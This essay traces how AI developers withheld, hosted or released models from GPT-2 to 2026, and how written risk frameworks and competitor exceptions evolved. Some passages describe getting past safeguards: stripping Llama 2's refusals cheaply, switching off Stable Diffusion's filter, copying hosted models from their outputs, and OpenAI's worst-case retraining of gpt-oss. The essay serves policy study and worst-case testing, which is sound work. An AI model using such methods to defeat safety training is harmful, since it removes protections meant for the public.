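Many researchers thought OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 to advertise it. Calling a model dangerously capable also makes it sound impressive, and academics already resented the credit that company laboratories won through publicity. One critic joked that a 0.8 improvement on the previous record on a standard test, WikiText-103, had made GPT-2 dangerous. The test measures *perplexity*, roughly the number of words a model is still choosing between at each step, and GPT-2 had lowered it from 18.3 to 17.48. The critic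 had picked a test on which GPT-2 improved little. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it had cut perplexity from 99 to 8.6. Neither test measures how well a model writes propaganda.

The charge of hype harms the precedent for withholding models more than it harms GPT-2's reputation. If the first system that a company withholds as dangerous turns out to be harmless, people have a reason to discount the next warning. OpenAI could answer that it had expressed doubt from the start, but a headline about an AI too dangerous to release is unlikely to convey that doubt.

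Others objected that withholding was futile. A professor at New York University thought that one person with enough computing power could reproduce GPT-2 in a month or two. OpenAI had foreseen this and claimed only that withholding the model would limit the first group of imitators and gain time for discussion, which it did. Chip Huyen, a machine-learning engineer then at Nvidia, thought that releasing the model in stages did little directly because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent by showing later developers that the option existed. A doctoral student told Shevlane that nobody can hold technology back and gave the atomic bomb as his example. That example is weakened by the fact that physicists' censorship in 1940 did keep some results from Germany.

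The most serious complaint was that withholding GPT-2 limited outside scrutiny. Rowan Zellers, of the University of Washington, thought that not releasing the model was the greatest danger, because researchers could not then prepare defences against people who would build their own. OpenAI put security ahead of scrutiny by deciding which groups could study the full model and requiring its approval for their research, while everyone else had only smaller versions and sample outputs. Zellers's own team had built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that they could learn to detect it. He sent the largest version to researchers who asked by email, vetting them only by searching for their names on Google. American officials had failed to find a quick, secure way to share the details of the H5N1 papers, and AI researchers had not found one for their models either.

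*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published on the fast.ai website the day after the announcement, set out the case for release but took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model. It called for people from several disciplines to help judge such risks. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company. It conceded that Photoshop had made fakery possible long before, but argued that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. It also argued that AI research could make lasting progress only if researchers considered how others might misuse their models.

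### Who followed OpenAI, and why

Several developers did hold back similar models over the following year. Their reasons varied a good deal.

| Developer and model | What it did | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI: Grover, May 2019 | Gave the largest version only to researchers; published it in September | Some colleagues thought such models dangerous; later, others had published |
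| Hugging Face: its own GPT-2, May 2019 | Withheld larger versions until OpenAI released its own | Fairness to OpenAI, whose work it had used |
| AI21 Labs: HAIM, August 2019 | Published only a small version | Respect for OpenAI's judgement, though it thought the risk exaggerated |
| Nvidia: Megatron, August 2019 | Published the training code but not the model | Fear of bad publicity, according to Cameron |
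| Google: a chatbot, January 2020 | Withheld the model | Safety and bias |
| Microsoft: Turing-NLG, early 2020 | Withheld the model | Worries about generated text, according to Cameron |

AI21 restricted its model because OpenAI had done so, which is the best evidence of a norm in Bicchieri's sense. The company disagreed with OpenAI about the danger and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology, but said it would follow OpenAI's lead for now. Hugging Face also waited for OpenAI, though mainly out of fairness, and expected the wait to be short. Zellers criticised the practice but copied it because he did not want to annoy people.

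The evidence about the large companies is weaker. Cameron had an interest in believing that OpenAI had influenced them, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers who built the models. Nvidia sells chips, so it gained more from code that helped others train large models than from giving away a finished one. Google might have kept a chatbot private anyway, for fear of what it would say.

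OpenAI counted more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 by August, when nobody had yet published a full-size model. Most of the first groups able to publish one did not do so immediately, but this restraint ended when just two students published theirs.

### The Partnership on AI and the survey

In March 2019 the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner about research publication, where researchers and corporate managers disagreed about whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing research. One guest, who had recently designed the review process at a major company laboratory, left keen to find out whether that process should include such a check. In June OpenAI and the Partnership began a joint project on publication norms.

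The project led to a 2021 white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which made six recommendations. It recommended that researchers discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, that research managers review those harms earlier and commend staff who pointed them out, and that conferences consider them in peer review. These recommendations applied to research in general and gave little guidance to a company deciding whether to publish a finished model after a worrying test result.

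*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, reported a survey of 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They answered in the autumn of 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. A strong majority thought that institutions doing machine-learning research should review work for potential harms before publishing it. Only about one in six of those invited replied, and people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to do so.

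Supporting a review is also a much weaker position than supporting a decision to withhold a model, since a researcher could favour reviews and still expect nearly all of them to end in publication. The majority's support for review was not a norm in Bicchieri's sense either, because in 2019 disapproval fell mostly on those who withheld work. Lawfare's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) described openness as a norm that the field's founders had created deliberately so that others could test and build on each advance.

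### Why staged release did not become general

Too many people could publish. The 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. Universities, which have little power to stop researchers from publishing, contributed to most of them. Researchers build their careers on papers, and a famous model that has been withheld is a good subject for one. The physicists of 1939 knew whom to contact, but OpenAI complained that it was often unclear whom to approach at another organisation about an unreleased model. The Grover, Brown and Salesforce teams all published without first consulting OpenAI's policy staff.

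Companies were better able to enforce restraint. They could require researchers to submit papers for internal review, and they employed lawyers and publicists who worried about scandals. Google and Microsoft followed OpenAI's example in withholding models, but they did not commit to a staged release, which had obliged OpenAI to publish its model eventually.

Staged release was also flawed because each stage put another set of weights on the internet. If OpenAI had then discovered serious misuse, it could have delayed the next version but not withdrawn the ones already released. With GPT-3, the next model in the series, OpenAI abandoned staged release in 2020 and offered access only through its own servers.

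## 2020 to 2023: hosted models, open weights and the race after ChatGPT

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI never published them. In June 2020 OpenAI opened an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software could send the model text and get back a continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The revenue would pay for its research. The model was so expensive to run that few organisations other than large companies could have used a downloaded copy. And if people misused the model, OpenAI could change who had access and for what.

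OpenAI reviewed each customer's GPT-3 application before it went live. It asked who the users would be, how the customer would handle misuse, and how much freedom users would have over what the model wrote. It said it would cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns.

### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) made this arrangement a general recommendation. Developers can let people use a trained model without giving them a copy of the file. Debates about publication had mostly concerned which information to withhold. Shevlane thought withholding information could never work well for a technology with both good and bad uses, because a user either knows too little to run the model or knows enough to run it for any purpose. Microsoft researchers, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they published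 it without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot, and the rest could not use it.

A developer that hosts its model can restrict particular uses without making the model less capable. For example, it can turn away customers who plan to use the model for medical diagnosis, rather than removing medicine from the training text. By contrast, the smaller versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI released first were worse at everything, including harmless uses. This was one reason Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access.

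The developer also has to stop users from rebuilding the model without its restrictions. Keeping the file private is not enough, because users can collect a hosted model's answers and train another model on them. Shevlane suggested limiting the number of queries, which slows this copying.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane answered that a person who downloads a model can use it freely but has no say in how others use it, and that governments could set the rules for access. He is right on the first point, but no government was setting such rules for GPT-3, so OpenAI set them alone.

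### Safety and revenue as motives for hosting

Before GPT-3 existed, OpenAI already planned to earn money from its models. In 2019, while still releasing GPT-2 in stages, it announced an investment from Microsoft and wrote that it intended to license some of its technology to cover the cost of computing (quoted in TechTalks). In September 2020, it announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

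Revenue is enough to explain why OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its servers, since few people pay for something they can download. It explains less well why the company turned away paying customers. According to Shevlane, OpenAI was keen in 2021 to stop customers from building open-ended chatbots, though it would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. Fear of scandal, which can itself be commercial, could explain some of this caution. After two years of running the API, OpenAI reported that misuse had often taken different forms from those it had feared most, and that basic safety research made its systems more useful commercially. If so, OpenAI often had both safety and commercial reasons for the same decision.

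OpenAI could also loosen the same controls. In November 2022 it launched an open-ended chatbot of its own, ChatGPT. By then its models behaved better and it had more experience monitoring them, but hosting the models had not obliged it to keep the earlier limit.

Other companies that sold language models, including AI21 Labs, Cohere and later Anthropic, also hosted them. They may have learned from OpenAI how to review customers and write rules of use, but they had little need of its example to choose hosting. Software companies had sold services this way for years, and Google's image-recognition service recognised only a fixed set of celebrities' faces and limited who could use that feature. In Bicchieri's terms, hosting was mostly a habit that each company had its own reasons to follow. A norm is more likely to be found in the safeguards attached to hosting, because they reduce sales.

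### Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and Llama 2

In the spring of 2022, OpenAI offered its image generator DALL-E 2 to people on a waiting list, and Google showed a similar model, Imagen, without releasing it. That August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which had already leaked. Anyone with a good home graphics card could then generate images without a company's permission. The software included a filter for sexual images, but users could turn it off by editing the code.

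Five weeks later OpenAI dropped DALL-E 2's waiting list. It credited better safety systems, which it had developed while watching how early users behaved. OpenAI also had a free competitor by then, which made a waiting list less useful, so the timing fits both explanations.

In February 2023, Meta tried a compromise with its language model LLaMA, publishing a paper but sending the weights only to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. In March, a team at Stanford University trained the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's hosted models. The resulting model followed instructions much as OpenAI's did and cost less than $600 to make. This was the copying that Shevlane had warned about, and it was cheap because the team started with a model Meta had already trained.

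In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most companies to use it commercially. The licence prohibited various harmful uses, but Meta had no way to monitor for them. Meta had trained the chat versions to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers soon removed the refusals from one version for under $200.

Meta may have learned from the leak that it could publish weights without disaster, and it saw from outside work on LLaMA what it could gain. But Meta had already shared language models with researchers before the leak. It also earned its money from advertising, so publishing a model did not give up revenue as it would for a company that sells access, and Meta could hope for free improvements and weaker rivals. Its business may therefore explain the choice better than any precedent does.

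Whatever its motive, such a release reduces what later developers can achieve by being careful. A company that hosts a model can still publish its weights later, but it cannot recall weights it has already published. After the release of Llama 2, a developer with a model of similar ability could still refuse dangerous requests, but a determined user could take the same request to a copy of Llama 2 with its refusals removed. The developer's caution would still prevent some harm, because many people use whatever is easiest, but it would prevent less than before while losing the developer just as many customers.

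One developer is also enough to make a capability public. Suppose ten developers can each build a certain model, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of publishing the weights. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If five of the ten promise never to publish and keep their word, the chance falls only to 41 percent. Precedent can make this worse, since the first release may lead a second developer to see publishing as normal, but the first release usually matters most.

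A released model sets this floor only at its own level of ability. Llama 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so by hosting GPT-4 rather than releasing its weights, OpenAI still withheld abilities that Llama 2 lacked. How long such a gap lasts became a pressing question with the open-weight cyber models of 2026.

### The unreleased Claude and the launch of ChatGPT

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, but did not release it. In a 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei said the company had worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* adds that, by his account, Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI as a result. He was speaking years later and his account reflects well on his company, but Anthropic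 clearly did lose the lead.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". The chatbot was built on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI's customers were already using widely. The launch therefore added much less direct risk than releasing a new model of the same ability would have, although the free chat window brought in many people who would never have written software for the API.

The effect on competitors was much larger. Google set up a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews, and announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Lawfare credited ChatGPT with triggering enormous investments by the large technology companies, which sped up progress further. Google's response is some of the strongest evidence of a precedent effect in these years, because the company had already built a chatbot and withheld it in January 2020. In December 2022, its managers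 learned that the public wanted chatbots and that a rival was already supplying them.

Any effect of Anthropic's restraint is harder to find. Withholding Claude may have delayed the race that followed ChatGPT by several months, but it did not persuade OpenAI to wait. Some observers suspect that OpenAI launched ChatGPT partly because people there had heard about Claude or seen a demonstration of it. That is speculation, but the rivals a company hopes to influence may still learn about a model it keeps from the public, which is a real weakness of quiet restraint. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, after others had begun selling comparable products.

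### Restraint as a costly signal

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner interpreted these choices in *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They asked how governments and companies can convince others of their intentions when anyone can claim to be responsible. Their answer was the *costly signal*, a statement or action for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down or breaks its promise.

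| Type of signal | When the sender pays | An example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building test facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover the money | Investment in models that people can interpret |

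The three researchers treated Anthropic's delay as an installment cost. Anthropic gave up revenue by holding Claude back until another company had released something similar, and so showed that it was willing to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". The researchers thought Anthropic did this to promote norms of responsible development. The Decoder reported their analysis as praise for a competitor of OpenAI, where Toner was on the board from 2021 until late 2023 (Fortune, 2024).

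Anthropic lost something by delaying Claude's release, but the delay fits the definition of a costly signal poorly. Anthropic had made no public promise in 2022 to withhold Claude, so launching it would have broken no commitment. A signal must also be visible to others, and outsiders can't tell a company that is holding back a finished chatbot from one that has no chatbot or one whose chatbot doesn't work yet.

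As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an observer in mid-2022 thinks an AI company is equally likely to be cautious or careless. One company in ten has a chatbot ready, whatever its character. A cautious company holds back a finished chatbot 80 percent of the time, and a careless one 20 percent. If the observer knows only that the company has launched nothing, the probability that it is cautious rises from 50 to about 52 percent. If the observer also knows that the company has a chatbot ready, the probability rises to 80 percent, so nearly all the evidence of caution depends on knowing that the chatbot exists.

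A company can supply that knowledge afterwards, as Anthropic did, but a late explanation is easier to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists among the main problems with signals of good intent how easily a company can send one without doing what it stands for. Outsiders would have to check that the old model existed, that it was good enough to launch, and that the company held it back out of caution. Announcing the model at the time would be more convincing, but it could start the race that the company wanted to avoid.

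*Decoding Intentions* is more persuasive about OpenAI. In March 2023 the company published a *system card* for GPT-4, a long account of the model's dangers and OpenAI's tests for them. Researchers welcomed it, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged that it did less to convince the wider public that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* draws the general lesson that not all signals are intentional. OpenAI presumably launched ChatGPT to see how people would use it, but Google's managers treated the launch as a challenge.

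Sam Altman evidently cared how outsiders interpreted OpenAI's conduct. According to a New York Times account relayed by Futurism, he reprimanded Toner in an email and complained that her paper put the company at risk during a federal investigation.

### Forecasting a precedent before the launch of GPT-4

OpenAI tried to estimate part of the precedent effect of GPT-4 before releasing it, which developers have rarely done. In the system card, included in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company described a worry it called *acceleration risk*: that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. It gave this as one of its reasons for spending six months on safety work before the launch. (Another copy of the passage says eight months. Training had ended in August 2022, about seven months before.)

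OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changing the date, the publicity and the way it sold GPT-4 would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that delaying the launch by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT users on 14 March 2023, without waiting the further six months. It streamed a live demonstration and listed companies already building on the model. Microsoft revealed the same day that its Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 for weeks. The launch was not obviously quieter than GPT-3's. OpenAI did not explain in the system card why it had decided against the longer delay, or whether the forecasts had changed its plans.

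OpenAI said it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity has a limited effect when a new capability is easy for people to use, which is a reason to doubt that silence would have helped much. It named no product, but the description fits ChatGPT, which became famous through its users. OpenAI also studied GPT-4's effect on international stability and concluded that the most likely result was more demand for competing products in other countries.

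The published forecasts suggest that an earlier and louder launch would make Δp in the first section's formula positive, but not whether it would be a tenth of a percentage point or twenty points. OpenAI did not report how many forecasters took part, how far they disagreed, or which indicators they used. The indicators matter because a delay could improve one without making any rival more careful. If one was the date by which some rival matched GPT-4, for example, a six-month delay could have improved it simply by giving rivals less time to study the model. OpenAI also did not publish an estimate of the losses from delaying, or of the chance that a less careful company would launch first.

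OpenAI called its method experimental, and even better reporting would not make its forecasts fully checkable. Forecasters earn their track records on questions that events later settle. Suppose they had put the chance that a major rival would cut its safety testing within a year at 40 percent after a March launch and 30 percent after a September one. Once OpenAI launched in March, people could check only the first number, and a single outcome would be weak evidence. Nobody could check the 30 percent or the ten-point difference, which was what OpenAI wanted to know.

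## 2023 to February 2026: written risk thresholds and exceptions for what rivals release

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it had no published rule for how dangerous a model had to be before the company would hold it back. Anthropic published such a rule for its own models, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. Under the policy's if-then commitments, if a model crossed a *capability threshold*, for example by giving real help to people trying to make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The research centre GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level.

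Anthropic also hoped that its rivals would introduce similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or shape future laws, as it later recalled (Anthropic, 2026).

### How far rivals copied the policy

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. All three companies planned to retest a model whenever its *effective compute* had grown by a set factor. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method.

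| First version | Levels | When to test again | If safeguards were not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | AI Safety Levels | At 4 times the effective compute, or after three months | Pause |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Low to critical, in four risk areas | At 2 times | No release above "medium"; no further development above "high" |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Critical capability levels, in four areas | At 6 times, or after three months of fine-tuning | Hold deployment or development, or add other precautions |

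All three companies planned to name dangerous abilities in advance, test for them as models grew, and say what they would do if they found them, but they differed on most of the details. OpenAI tracked persuasion as well as weapons and hacking, and allowed itself to keep developing some models it considered too dangerous to release. Google DeepMind left itself the most discretion over whether to stop.

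Amodei's claim that rivals followed within a few months is more accurate for OpenAI, which took three months, than for Google DeepMind, which took eight. Both companies had other reasons to write a framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had developed the idea of responsible scaling policies and advised Anthropic on its version. OpenAI credits METR's proposal in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The British government had also asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and OpenAI announced that October that it was writing one. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul.

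Two footnotes in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are better evidence that it copied parts of its rivals' policies. When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, it adopted separate reports on what a model can do and on how well its safeguards work. In the footnotes, OpenAI noted that these reports parallel Anthropic's updated policy and that a framework from Meta had informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

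Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below its thresholds. By March 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies. But each company chose its own thresholds, so a company could keep the promise even with lax ones.

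In August 2025 METR (2025) made frameworks easier to copy by putting a template into the public domain, with example wording for a hypothetical developer and blanks to fill in. Governments were also starting to require frameworks by law, and according to GovAI, the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Once a law requires a framework, publishing one is no longer evidence that a company follows a norm. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements in California and Europe, and keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go further. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays an October 2026 complaint from Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, that Anthropic was the first company to write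 such a weaker alternative, with nothing binding on the use of models inside the company. If Calvin is right about the order, Anthropic may have set an example of minimal compliance as well as one of caution.

### The marginal-risk clause

OpenAI added a marginal-risk clause to its framework in April 2025. The clause applies when another leading developer builds or releases a system at OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards.

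OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by writing, without human help, working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. OpenAI normally requires strong safeguards before it deploys a High model, and requires them during development for a Critical one.

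To use the clause, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI therefore could not lower its safeguards in secret or reduce them to a careless rival's level. But OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met the conditions, and it gives no number for a meaningful increase in risk. Its safety advisers also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever they review safeguards, and none of the three conditions applies to that review. A rival's release could therefore influence a decision even if OpenAI never invoked the clause. Fortune (2025)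 reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it.

Anthropic had written such an exception before OpenAI did. In a footnote to version 2.0 of its RSP, in October 2024, it said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act, but it did not promise to stay more careful than the rival.

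Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that some precautions lose much of their value unless the whole field takes them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. In a framework published the same month, Meta, which had already released the weights of Llama 2, reserved its most severe risk rating for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model could therefore avoid that rating if people could already achieve the same thing with a rival's model.

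Four of the largest developers thus wrote some form of exception within about six months. They may have partly copied each other, but each could also see for itself that being careful alone would lose it business. OpenAI's clause may soon change. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

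### How small steps add up

This example uses invented numbers and a simpler rule than OpenAI's. Suppose nothing dangerous is available at the start, and every developer agrees that a new model may add at most 5 units of risk to what is already available.

| Model | Its risk | Already available | Added | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's | 10 | 0 | 10 | No, but the rival releases it anyway |
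| A second developer's | 14 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| A third developer's | 18 | 14 | 4 | Yes |

At the start, the rule would have blocked both of the later models. After one breach, two developers who follow the rule raise the risk from 10 to 18 units. Even without the breach, developers could follow the rule and release models at 5, 10, 15 and 20 units, ending above 18. From a starting level B, *n* releases can raise the available risk to B + 5*n*, so the rule limits how much risk each release adds but not the total. OpenAI had compared the last two versions of GPT-2 in the same way.

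A fixed baseline prevents this. The second developer's model adds 14 units to the original level of zero, so it fails whatever the rival has done. Part of OpenAI's framework uses a fixed baseline, comparing the help a model gives a novice trying to make a known biological weapon with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release therefore cannot stop a model from counting as High on that test. It can only lead OpenAI to require weaker safeguards for that model. The promise to stay more protective than the rival also limits the release's effect, but a much more capable model with slightly better safeguards can still be more dangerous than the rival's.

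Defenders of such exceptions reply that refusing people what they can already get protects nobody. In the illustration, this is true of at most 10 of the second model's 14 units. The argument is sound if would-be attackers can get the same help just as easily elsewhere and nobody can withdraw it. A rival's open weights come closest to meeting both conditions. Once those are available, refusals mostly inconvenience honest users, including people defending their systems.

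The argument is weaker if the rival's model is hosted, because the rival can repair its safeguards or withdraw the model. Suppose the rival withdrew its 10-unit model a month after the second developer's launch. The second model, which passed the test by adding only 4 units, would then account for all 14. OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between hosted and open rivals. The argument also leaves out precedent, since each developer that uses the exception may give the next one a higher baseline to cite.

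### An open release and two cautious ratings

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the first language models whose weights it had published since GPT-2. In January, after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with an open model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. Competition probably influenced the release more than any change in how dangerous it was to publish weights.

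Under the April framework, OpenAI had to test a model with roughly the access an attacker would have, and an attacker who has the weights can retrain the model. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, and described the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They retrained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a computer system to find hidden text. They then compared the retrained versions with other companies' open models and with o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models.

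The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but on most biology tests at least one of those models already came close. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The comparison with o3 is more reassuring than the one with other open models, because rivals cannot make an absolute threshold easier to meet by releasing stronger models. A developer that relied only on the latter could justify a long series of small increases. In its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. This limit of the study matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because OpenAI could not take gpt-oss back if someone later got more out of it than Wallace's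 team had.

OpenAI was more cautious with some of its hosted models. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. On 5 February 2026 it took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's rule in both cases was to assume that a model had crossed a threshold unless it could rule that out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI took the same approach when considering whether to rate a later model, Astra, as Critical.

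Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI's first precautionary rating came two months later and may have been influenced by that decision. But both companies had the same problem with their tests. Anthropic says its models had begun to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Laboratory studies might have resolved the question, but stronger models were available by the time they ended.

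Under this uncertainty, Anthropic had reason to protect its own models as a precaution, but little evidence to persuade anyone else. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could show other companies and governments why they should act. By its own account, its doubts about whether a model had crossed one made that case weak.

The companies could also change the rules as a threshold came near. Eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) describes the amendment as minor. Earlier, in its first year under the policy, the company had finished one round of tests three days late, and it then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It disclosed both changes, but rivals could see that a company can change its written commitments.

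### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pledge

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

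Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also cited ambiguous tests, slow government action, and safeguards that no company could build alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the pledge in name by writing easy requirements for its higher safety levels, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

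Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
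| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, but it does promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever others do. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, and Anthropic must explain how it made the comparison. It has also promised to say when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise to stay more protective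 than the rival it cites.

The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good. The article summarizes the exception fairly but omits the promises that remain. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Anthropic had revised the policy four times by 8 July, and version 3.4 still contains the appendix on competitors.

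Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes at Anthropic, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change before it had to break a promise, but he thinks it still broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In a second post, he calls the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments. He also agrees with the forecaster Peter Wildeford that if Anthropic does not meet the standards it recommends to everyone, its experiment in voluntary self-government has largely failed.

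Both sides have a point, because the old pledge was meant both to reduce risk directly and to serve as a signal. If rivals had ignored it, it could have failed to reduce risk or even increased it. It was valuable as a signal because Anthropic would face consequences for breaking it, a kind of commitment that *Decoding Intentions* calls tying hands. In February 2026 rivals learned that the company best known for such a pledge would withdraw it under competitive pressure. The October 2024 footnote should have warned them, but few people give a footnote as much weight as the main promise. The withdrawal gave rivals less reason to believe other companies' pledges and more reason to think they could withdraw their own.

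Version 3.0 also made Anthropic's promise to hold back conditional on its competitors doing the same, whereas the earlier promise had applied whatever they did. This brought Anthropic's position closer to that of someone following a norm in Bicchieri's sense. In principle, a conditional promise can encourage cooperation, because a rival that holds back gets the same in return. But Anthropic requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were five, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of providing that evidence, there would be about a 33 percent chance that all five did.

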